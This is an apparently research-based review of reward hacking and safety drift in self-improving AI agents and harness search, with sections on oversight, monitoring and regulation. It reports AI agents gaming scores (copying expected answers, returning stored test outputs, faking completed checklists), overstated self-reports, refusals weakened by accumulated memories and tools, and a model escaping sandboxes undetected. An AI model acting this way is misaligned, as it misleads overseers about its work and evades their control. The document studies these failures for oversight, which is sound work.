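A candidate's score is the sum of its quality and some error, so a loop that keeps the highest scores favors overrated candidates as well as good ones. Suppose quality and error vary independently, following bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is then error. If the error curve is twice as wide as the quality curve, four-fifths of the lead is error. This can happen late in a search, when the easy improvements are gone and the remaining candidates are about equally good.

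More attempts raise the chance of finding a rare exploit, just as they raise the chance of finding a rare excellent program. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw that gives it the top score, the best of 10 candidates will be an exploit 1% of the time. With 3,000 candidates, that rises to 95%, even though the proposer behaves the same way in both cases. If new candidates are made by editing high-scoring parents, later candidates will also be edits of the exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the whole population.

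Some scoring errors don't harm the search. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks every candidate correctly. Errors cause trouble when they favor some candidates over others and the proposer can produce the favored ones.

Errors of this kind also differ from the luck that Hu and Tang measured, which usually shows up as a lower score on new tasks. An evaluator that overrates long answers will overrate them on new tasks too, so a held-out set helps only if something more reliable scores it.

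*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop meant to improve a prompt for grading code from 1 to 5. One candidate replaced the whole grading guide with a placeholder. The grader's replies no longer contained usable scores, so the software filled in a 3 for each missing one, a default that nobody had thought of as part of the evaluator. The reference scores happened to be closer to 3 than the original grader's 4s and 5s were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop chose the broken prompt.

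Missing checks have the same effect. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. The evaluator did not check that the programs stayed within the memory limit, and the search produced two different exploits. In one run, the researchers had to discard the program from iteration 1,264 and report the one from iteration 1,073.

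Search algorithms surprised researchers in these ways before language models existed. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected solutions from across machine learning. They argue that today's large models can make the old problems worse.

### When the model knows

A capable model can also notice a flaw in the scoring and use it deliberately. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this in eight settings. In one, the model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The evaluator checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed that an article it had to summarize was missing, read the scoring code and made up a summary. Every frontier model in the study exploited such flaws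 at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often.

Wahi describes a working system for reviewing contracts in which agents that could read files found the results of earlier evaluations, including the expected answers, and copied them. One agent wrote that it would "output this exact string". The agents scored 100% on 47 cases, while an agent with the same instructions but no access to files scored 68.1%.

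The two kinds of hacking call for different precautions. Someone reading the agents' reasoning could have caught the copying, but the broken grading prompt could have won without any plan to cheat for a reader to find. A perfectly honest proposer would not produce deliberate exploits, but selection could still favor accidental ones.

### The first experiments

In 2024, three research groups showed that reward hacking can arise while a model's weights stay fixed. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose outputs change the world, which changes what the models read next. It describes two processes, *output refinement* and *policy refinement*. In output refinement, feedback changes what the model produces. An agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter might reread its earlier tweets and make the next ones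 more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In policy refinement, feedback changes how the agent pursues its goal. An agent whose payment fails might try a method that its user never authorized. A test made of fixed questions would miss both processes, because the harmful behavior develops only as the model responds to the effects of its own actions.

In the Twitter example, engagement does rise, and the harm is to something the score leaves out. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studies a score that inaccurately measures what it is supposed to measure. The experiment started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One copy of a model judged each essay, giving written advice and scores from 1 to 10. Another copy revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Human graders, three per essay,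 used the same written criteria, but each saw only one version of any essay.

When one copy of GPT-3.5 wrote the essays and another judged them, the judge's ratings rose well above the human ones, and the human ratings fell in the last round. The judge and the human graders agreed on continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which rated each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, gave ratings that stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays therefore can't fully explain the inflated ratings.

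The gap was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. It was not statistically significant when one saw one round and the other saw three. The researchers suspect that shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4's ratings were also too high, but human ratings of its later essays rose as well.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reflection could lead a model to an exploit it would almost never try on its own. In the main task, the model has a checklist of unfinished research work and can earn a high reward only by editing the checklist to make the work look complete. After each attempt, the model sees its reward and, if the reward is low, a prompt to reflect on how to do better.

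GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 independent attempts, but it did so in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. For the other models, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%, and stronger models tended to edit the checklist after fewer rounds. More attempts alone could hardly explain these increases, so the feedback was responsible, much as it was when the answer was hidden in the feedback on a prompt.

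The task shows what models can do under pressure, not how often they would do it in ordinary use, because there was no honest way to earn the high reward and the models were repeatedly prompted to improve. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that the reasoning was not always clearly deceptive, since a model sometimes tried to finish the remaining work even though the instructions had ruled that out. On the most extreme task, reflection alone never led either of the two models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to rewrite the code that calculated its reward.

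### How often coding agents hack

Researchers at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², measured the problem on a larger scale in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each improved 43 KernelBench programs for graphics chips and solutions to 10 ALE-Bench programming-contest problems. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the agent saw only a public score. For the graphics programs, the public score was the speed of the program by itself, while a hidden test measured how fast a whole model trained with it. For the contests, the public score covered a few of the test cases and the hidden score covered all of them.

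The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the public score without improving the hidden one. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs.

The definition of hacking depends only on the two scores, not on what the agent intended. Some edits that raise only the public score are real exploits, such as code that works only for a narrow range of inputs, but a genuine improvement can also count as hacking. If a program takes up 1% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 0.5%, which ordinary variation could hide. On ALE-Bench, hacking meant overfitting to the public test cases. The high hacking rates are good evidence that public scores overstate progress, but weaker evidence that agents cheat in most runs.

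The researchers also had the agent review its own run for signs of hacking and added any warning to its later prompts. The table shows the percentage of runs that counted as hacking, averaged over the three models.

| When the agent reviewed its run | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
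| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After every new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing every new best score helped most on KernelBench and did the most harm on ALE-Bench. Reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so that result may not replicate. Self-criticism does not change how attempts are scored, and the loop still keeps whichever attempt scores highest.

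*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 30 larger projects, from a small file parser to an operating system. Its visible tests check one feature at a time, and its hidden tests combine the same features. The difference between the two pass rates is called the *reward hacking gap*.

In one run, the agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. An early candidate, a real compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate recognized the visible tests and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

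Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately, and they did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share the information that combined queries need. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, since it follows from improving one test result at a time.

### Wrong tests and favorite words

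An evaluator can also mislead a model that already has the right answer. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, making both tests wrong. After every attempt, the model received one test that its program had failed. A correct program could fail only the two wrong tests, so any further feedback pushed the model away from the right answer.

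All six models in the experiment got worse over the following rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved steadily when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit a wrong test and change it back when a correct one appeared. GPT-5 made bad edits on 30 problems, compared with 57 for Claude.

The models rarely hard-coded the wrong answers. For most of them, the most common failure was to treat their original reading of the problem as a mistake and solve a different problem. This is closer to misplaced trust than to cheating, and the resulting program looks reasonable to a reader. With training on examples with wrong tests, one small Qwen model reached 50.5% accuracy after eight revisions, compared with 41.4% without it. The same training slightly lowered the model's score on another benchmark, apparently because it became less likely to act on feedback.

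Wahi saw incorrect feedback make a prompt worse in the contract system. A data error had labeled an agreement as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the evaluator marked the report as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

In another case from the same system, a model judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The exact figures are uncertain because the compliance tests had at most 19 cases each and Wahi reports single runs. But rerunning an unchanged test typically changed the result by at most one case, far too little to explain the increase.

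### More steps

More search against a visible score usually creates more opportunities for hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The upward trend is more informative than the exact percentages, because it is unclear what they measure. The abstract describes them as the share of reward hacking, while the main text describes them as the gap between how often the public score improved and how often real performance did. These are the same only if every real improvement also raised the public score. The figure at step 100 is also lower than the overall rate of 73.8%, so the researchers seem to have calculated the two differently.

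The researchers suggest that the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains, and that later steps increasingly select exploits. The split between quality and error would predict this pattern. On SpecBench, the gap also persisted with more search, and the worst cases often got worse. The typical gap stayed flatter under Karpathy's autoresearch method, which always keeps the best candidate so far.

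Larger projects also had larger gaps. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it was a poor predictor of any one project's gap.

### Stronger models

The evidence on model strength appears contradictory. GPT-4's essay ratings were less inflated than GPT-3.5's, and stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, but stronger models found the checklist exploit more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the exploitation rate by 32% to 170%. Allowing more reasoning per task raised the rate slightly on average, though for every model it lowered the rate in at least one setting.

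One explanation is that the experiments differ in whether honest work can earn a high score. On SpecBench it can, and a stronger model is more likely to build a program that really works. In the checklist task and most of the eight settings, the highest score requires an exploit, and a stronger model is better at finding one. If this is right, stronger models will hack less on tasks they can do and more on tasks that are impossible or badly specified. The ranking of models also depends on the type of task. Without self-review, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate of the three models on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%).

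### Different evaluators

Language-model judges tend to make consistent errors, which a search can learn to exploit. In Wahi's tests, a judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released the memory it used and would eventually crash, while a human expert gave it 1. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions did not improve its agreement with the reference scores. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, though another model had produced most of the reference scores.

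Comparing two outputs may be safer than scoring each one. *PrefPO* (2026) describes a method that improves prompts this way. A separate model flagged 37% of the method's prompts for gaming the evaluation, compared with 86% of TextGrad's. Both figures also depend on a model's judgment.

Evaluators that run code are more consistent, but they catch only the problems that someone thought to check for, as the incomplete transaction schedules showed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that reward hacking is frequent in AlphaEvolve experiments. One user's program redefined the "length" of a list. An assistant that reviewed experiments in advance caught many common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports unintentional reward hacking when researchers used AlphaEvolve to design tools for monitoring a model.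 The resulting programs improved on the starting design by less in the final tests than their scores during the search had suggested.

Adding tests helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 on one database project but grew by 25 points on the compiler project. They also evaluated a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, with a standard suite of more than 900 programs to test it during development. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it hadn't tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

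### Access to the tests

Agents have more ways to cheat when they can read or change the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents tests that contradict the task, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored performance on those tasks. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code that fitted only the visible cases.

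A loop can also show the agent one score and use a hidden one to decide what to keep. AIDE² did this when it rewrote its research agent. The agent saw public scores during each task, but the system accepted a rewrite only if hidden scores improved. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on graphics-chip programs, a type of task not used in the search. The hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, or about nine fewer hacks in 38 cases. The rate for the version that engineers had built was 39%.

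The researchers did not establish which rewrites caused the improvement. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that a hidden test will score the work, which may have helped. The agent also fixed a real fault in a scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. However, the fix also shows that the agent could alter how its work was scored.

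## What changes for oversight when an agent improves after it was tested?

Before a company releases an AI system, it usually tests what the system can do and which harmful requests it refuses. An agent that keeps editing its prompts, memory or tools may later behave differently, even though its model is the same. A developer who ships a new harness, or a customer who builds one, can cause the same kind of change.

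*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. The more an agent changes after its audit, the more oversight depends on monitoring and investigations.

### The argument

An old test result still holds if later edits to the harness don't change the tested behavior, so how much overseers can rely on old results depends largely on how often edits leave that behavior unchanged.

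Regulators often decide which models need the closest scrutiny by how much computing went into training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A loop that edits text or code adds nothing to this total, however much computing it uses to run the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code already consider the threshold too crude, because hundreds of models may soon exceed it, and suggest looking at capabilities as well.

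*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives an early estimate of what such a threshold can miss. It surveys improvements such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers, and estimates how much extra training compute would have given the same gain on a benchmark. Most improved results as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. An improvement equivalent to a fivefold increase could let a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ on that benchmark and still fall below the EU threshold. The estimates come from older models and single benchmarks, so they don't show that every ability improves by the same amount.

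In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord reached a related conclusion from the growing amount of compute that trained models use to answer questions. If a model's abilities depend on how much compute it uses for each answer, its training compute becomes a poorer guide to what people can do with it.

The training-compute threshold matters less for the largest models. They are already above it, so the rules apply to them however their harness changes. But a regulator can't tell from training compute when such a model needs new tests.

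Edits also stay in effect for later tasks. Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation produced in refining one answer may affect only that answer. Suppose an edit leads to a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 300 tasks has only a 3% chance of triggering that action, so an optimization loop will probably keep the edit if it raises the score. Over the next million tasks, the edit will cause about 100 harmful actions.

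An accepted edit may affect only some later tasks. A standing instruction is in the prompt each time, but a stored memory matters only when the agent retrieves it, and a tool only when the agent calls it. An edit that one person's assistant makes to itself may never reach other users.

### Can safety change without training?

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways agents improve themselves. In the best-known experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary bugs from SWE-bench Verified and wrote down the strategies it learned. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without these notes in its prompt.

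The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the notes, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack. The notes came from harmless work, so someone who knew only what the agent had been practising would have had little reason to expect the change.

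This is strong evidence that notes alone can weaken refusals, but it comes from one agent and one set of harmful requests. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't show how much of the drop in refusals came from the content of the notes and how much from the longer prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, which suggests that part of the problem was how much weight the agent gave them.

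An agent's memory can also mislead it about what people want. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory contained earlier actions and their ratings, but the new request required a different action. One medical agent had apparently learned that people rate reassurance highly, and it recommended deep breathing to a person who had been shot. Seven leading models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average with these memories, and none did without memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the result shows how easily memories can mislead a model, but not how often misleading ones arise.

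In another experiment, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers and was tested on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund since the previous test and received a high rating for it. A retest at round 50 would have given no warning, so a schedule of occasional retests could miss a sudden change like this one. Ten test requests in one simulation are too few to establish how common such changes are.

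Tools carry a different risk, since code that is safe for one task may be dangerous in the next. One test used 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first write a tool that unpacks an archive into a folder, then receive an archive containing a file path designed to overwrite something outside that folder. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the saved tool and the rest from careless use of a sound one. An agent that wrote new code each time might make the same mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of reuse alone.

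### Instructions, memory and tools compared

A year later, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, compared agents that had updated themselves with otherwise identical agents that had not. They let J_safe stand for the expected share of tasks on which an agent respects the relevant safety constraint. If A_0 is the agent before any updates and A_K is the agent after K of them, the updates have made it less safe when

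J_safe(A_K) < J_safe(A_0).

The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with 89 files including emails, calendars, health records and finances. Each of the 48 test sequences had five tasks that encouraged the agent to improve, followed by five safety tests during which the researchers switched off updates. Nobody attacked the agent or told it to behave badly. The first five tasks rewarded being faster, more complete or more consistent, and every safety test had a safe solution.

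Each agent could change only one part of its harness: its standing instructions (called the controller in the paper), its memory handling, or its tools. The models tested were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could change | Safety tests failed | How the failures often arose |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 38.8% | A new "always" or "by default" rule took priority over an earlier safety rule |
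| Memory | 37.1% | The agent lost track of when or where a piece of information applied |
| Tools | 55.8% | The agent reused a tool in a setting it did not suit |

In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked, when it should have removed them by default. Tools had the highest failure rate overall, but the choice of model mattered just as much. With memory updates, for example, Grok 4.3 failed 18.8% of the tests and Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0%.

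The updated agents failed 43.9% of the 720 safety tests, and the unchanged agents failed none. The zero is mostly a result of how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tasks that the unchanged agent handled safely, then rewrote them up to five times, looking for versions that only the updated agent failed.

A fairer comparison includes all the versions tried along the way. In 3,435 attempts each, the updated agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged agents 833 times (24%). This difference is far too large to be chance, but the tasks still came from a search for failures. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary feedback can lead to unsafe updates, but not how often this happens in normal use.

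As intended, the updates also raised the agents' completion rate on the same tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. A developer who watched only this figure would have kept most of the updates.

Das and colleagues also caution that their method traces a failure to the updating process as a whole and can't identify which edit caused it. Identifying the edit would require comparing the agent with a second one that differed only in that edit. They did not test agents that can change all three parts at once, as many real agents can.

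### Reasons to worry less

People can compare a changed prompt or tool with the previous version and restore the old one. Wahi notes that someone reading the text can spot copied answers or a new instruction to use an outside tool.

The fixed model also limits what edits can do. Many harness gains come from drawing out abilities the model already had, so testers who searched hard for those abilities before release may have seen most of what a later harness will reveal. But tests of the most a model can do provide little evidence of how it will behave after reading its own notes. Qwen3-Coder could presumably write harmful code all along, but its refusal rate changed.

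Many gains are also small or limited to one task. The Meta-Harness search, for example, raised a strong agent's score by less than two tasks out of 89. But safety doesn't have to change in proportion to the score. The 45-point drop in Qwen3-Coder's refusals wouldn't show up in its bug-fixing results.

Updates can also make an agent safer. When AIDE² rewrote its research agent and used hidden scores to choose among the rewrites, the agent's rate of reward hacking fell. Without a new test, nobody knows whether an edit made after release has left the agent more or less safe.

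A bad edit is harder to undo once later edits have built on it. Suppose an agent notes that refunds please customers, turns the note into a general rule, then writes a tool that offers refunds automatically. Deleting the note leaves the rule and the tool in place. Restoring the whole harness to its state before the note would remove all three, but also every useful edit made since. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which draws on 683 papers, finds little evidence on how to repair edits that built on a bad one, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

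### Can a reviewer tell what an edit will do?

Being able to read an edit helps only if the reader can foresee its effects. Shao and colleagues describe a case where the effects were hard to foresee. They used an automatic search called AFlow to improve a coding system that at first produced one answer per problem. After 20 rounds of testing on ordinary programming exercises, the best version generated three answers and used another step to settle on a final one.

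The system's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though engineers often use this technique and nothing in the new version mentions safety. The final step tended to select the more detailed answer. When one answer only printed a message to imitate a malicious program and another communicated with an attacker's server, it selected the second.

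Simple arithmetic shows how three answers could have this effect. If each answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be refusals only 4.8% of the time. A final step that picks a non-refusal whenever there is one would bring the refusal rate close to the one the researchers measured. The three answers were probably not independent, since a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, so this is at best part of the explanation. Still, a reviewer who considered only the code's effect on programming exercises would have had no reason to do the calculation.

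Reviewers may not read every edit, because a loop can produce dozens of versions in a few days, and the rewritten ALFWorld harness alone had 503 lines. Reading the model's own explanation of each change and its stated confidence that the change will help would be quicker. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested how reliable such reports are.

Researchers used Contexto, a game in which players try to find a hidden word. The game ranks each guess by how close it is in meaning to the hidden word, which has rank 1. A language model proposed words inside an evolutionary search. With each proposal, it reported the probability that the word would rank in the top 100 and gave a reason. Since the game ranks every valid guess, the researchers could check almost all of the 12,249 reports.

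| Model | Average stated chance of a top-100 word | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% |

The models overstated their success by factors of 4.8 to 9.3, but their confidence was still somewhat useful for ranking proposals. When one Gemma proposal reached the top 100 and another did not, Gemma had been more confident in the successful one about 72% of the time. A reviewer could use such reports to decide which edits to check first, but not which to skip.

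The search also gave the model each proposal's reason when the model wrote the next version. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 of these steps, replacing the original reason with an unrelated one, filler text or nothing. None of the replacements measurably changed which words the model proposed or how well they ranked, even though the explanations looked like part of the search's reasoning. Written feedback did help in the earlier experiments, where it contained facts about the task that the model didn't already have.

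The search kept the best-ranked proposals, but their reports were no more accurate than those of the rejected proposals.

The study used one word game and fairly small models, and guessing a word is far simpler than editing a harness. A stronger model that has read pages of logs may well explain its edits better. But a loop that selects edits by task score does not reward better explanations, and in most harness searches nobody checks the explanations.

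### Watching the agent at work

If reviewers can't foresee what an edit will do, they can still watch what the agent does afterward. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Developers often have a second model read an agent's actions and written reasoning and stop the agent before it does harm.

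Das and colleagues built a monitor of this kind. They traced each risk in Kimi K2.5's reasoning, such as an unsupported claim or a private detail, from where it entered to see whether the agent corrected it. The unchanged agents left 27.8% of these risks uncorrected and the updated agents left 46.6%, so the effect of the updates was partly visible in what the agents wrote.

The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% after changes to tools. When a tool leaks private data, the agent's reasoning can look harmless because the fault is in the tool's code.

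False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than you might expect from these numbers. Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs are harmful. Among 10,000 outputs, this monitor would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 960 safe ones, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning also requires access to that reasoning. Das and colleagues had to leave out Grok 4.3, whose provider encrypts its full reasoning, and they had only short summaries from GPT-5.6 Luna. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

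According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model in the tests could do this only with problems that take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

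In another test, the institute instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, restricted environments meant to contain them, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the test runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complex actions. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

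None of these tests involved an agent that edits itself, but they matter here because a written record of reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that an edit has changed an agent's behavior. If models need to write down less of their reasoning, a monitor like the one in SEABench will have less to read. Overseers can still read the edited prompts and code, but the AFlow example shows that this may not be enough.

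### What the rules require after release

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed of the current rules. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, explicitly names several changes that involve no training. The strongest version of the argument, that current rules ignore everything except training, is therefore wrong about this code.

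Before releasing such a model, a company must assess its systemic risks and explain in a report why they are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. The code's examples include new tools or more computing per answer that materially change the model's capabilities or *propensities* (how it tends to behave), and a material change in how other systems use the model. Such an update also requires a new full risk assessment. If the company changed the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

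Companies must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can be based on time, training compute, the compute used per answer or the tools a model can use. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed. They must also tell regulators about developments that affect their safeguards, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to understand.

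As written, the code covers an agent that improves through its harness. Whether it works in practice depends on who notices the change and who decides that it is "material". A loop usually makes many small edits, and each may look too minor to report even if together they change the agent a lot. In the customer-service simulation, a single well-rated refund was enough to cause a large change. An agent that accepts one edit a day would accumulate about 180 between six-monthly reports.

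Customers' changes are even harder to track. The code's safety chapter applies to companies that provide models, which need only describe what they know about how other systems use their model. A customer's agent may rewrite its tools without the provider finding out. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and a harness search uses no training compute.

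Developers also have their own safety frameworks, and a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed five, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and better methods for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no precise measure of how much they add. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, if they made earlier reports on it out of date.

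Both companies had recognized the problem by 2025, though developers often revise these documents and the current versions may differ. A six-month rule is easy to check but poorly suited to agents that can change in an afternoon. A rule based on significance is more flexible, but it relies on the company to judge what is significant. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considered the EU code's safety requirements far stricter than industry practice when the code came out.

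California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also leaves much to the developer. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when releasing a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Someone could reasonably argue that a new harness doesn't modify the model at all.

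New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Incidents must be reported whether training or a text edit caused them, so reporting doesn't depend on what counts as a modification. But reports come after the harm, and tracing the harm to its cause requires a record of which prompts, memories and tools the agent was using at the time.

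These rules also deal mainly with catastrophic or large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. An assistant that shares a medical record with the wrong person, or a service agent that gives away refunds, would usually fall well below that level. Most of the failures Shao, Das and their colleagues found are of this everyday kind, and preventing them is largely left to the companies that run the agents and to privacy and consumer law.

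## How can the strength of such an optimizer be measured?

Knowing how much an agent's improvement loop can achieve helps in deciding whether the agent has changed enough to need new tests. A useful measure separates what the search adds from what the model could do without it. The final score doesn't do this, because a strong model may reach it on the first attempt and a weak one after thousands of guesses.

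### Four measures

The most common measure is a curve of the best score so far against the number of evaluations, tokens or dollars. It shows where progress levels off but not whether feedback helped. The same gain can also mean different things on different tasks. A gain of 0.002 was enough to set a record in circle packing but would usually be noise in a prompt's accuracy.

The area under this curve combines speed and final quality in one number, but the ranking of two optimizers can depend on how many evaluations the researcher runs. Suppose optimizer A scores zero for 10 evaluations and then stays at 0.8, while optimizer B scores zero for 80 evaluations and then stays at 1.0. Over 100 evaluations, the area divided by the number of evaluations is 0.72 for A and 0.20 for B. Over 1,000 evaluations, it is 0.79 for A and 0.92 for B.

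A third measure is the number of independent samples needed to match the loop. Let p be the chance that one sample reaches a chosen target, and P the chance that one run of the loop does. At least one of N samples reaches the target with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to P gives

N = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p).

This number, N, has the same meaning on every task, but its value depends on the target. Even a good loop looks useless if most samples reach the target, and N can't be calculated if none do.

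*Selection strength* expresses how rare a result is among independent attempts:

bits = −log₂(share of independent attempts that do at least as well).

If half of all attempts do at least as well as a result, that result is worth 1 bit. If only 1 in 1,024 do, it is worth 10 bits. The best of N samples is typically worth about log₂ N bits, so each extra bit requires twice as many samples. In the earlier example of the 12 category names, a complete prompt is worth 12 bits if the model guesses each name correctly half the time.

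Bits measure only how rare a result is, so an exploit that almost no independent attempt finds gets a very high number, whatever its value. The number of bits for the same result can also fall when a system improves. If 1% of an old model's attempts reach a target, reaching it counts as 6.6 bits, but it counts as only 2 bits for a newer model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts. A safety evaluator would therefore need the model's own success rate as well as the bits that the search adds.

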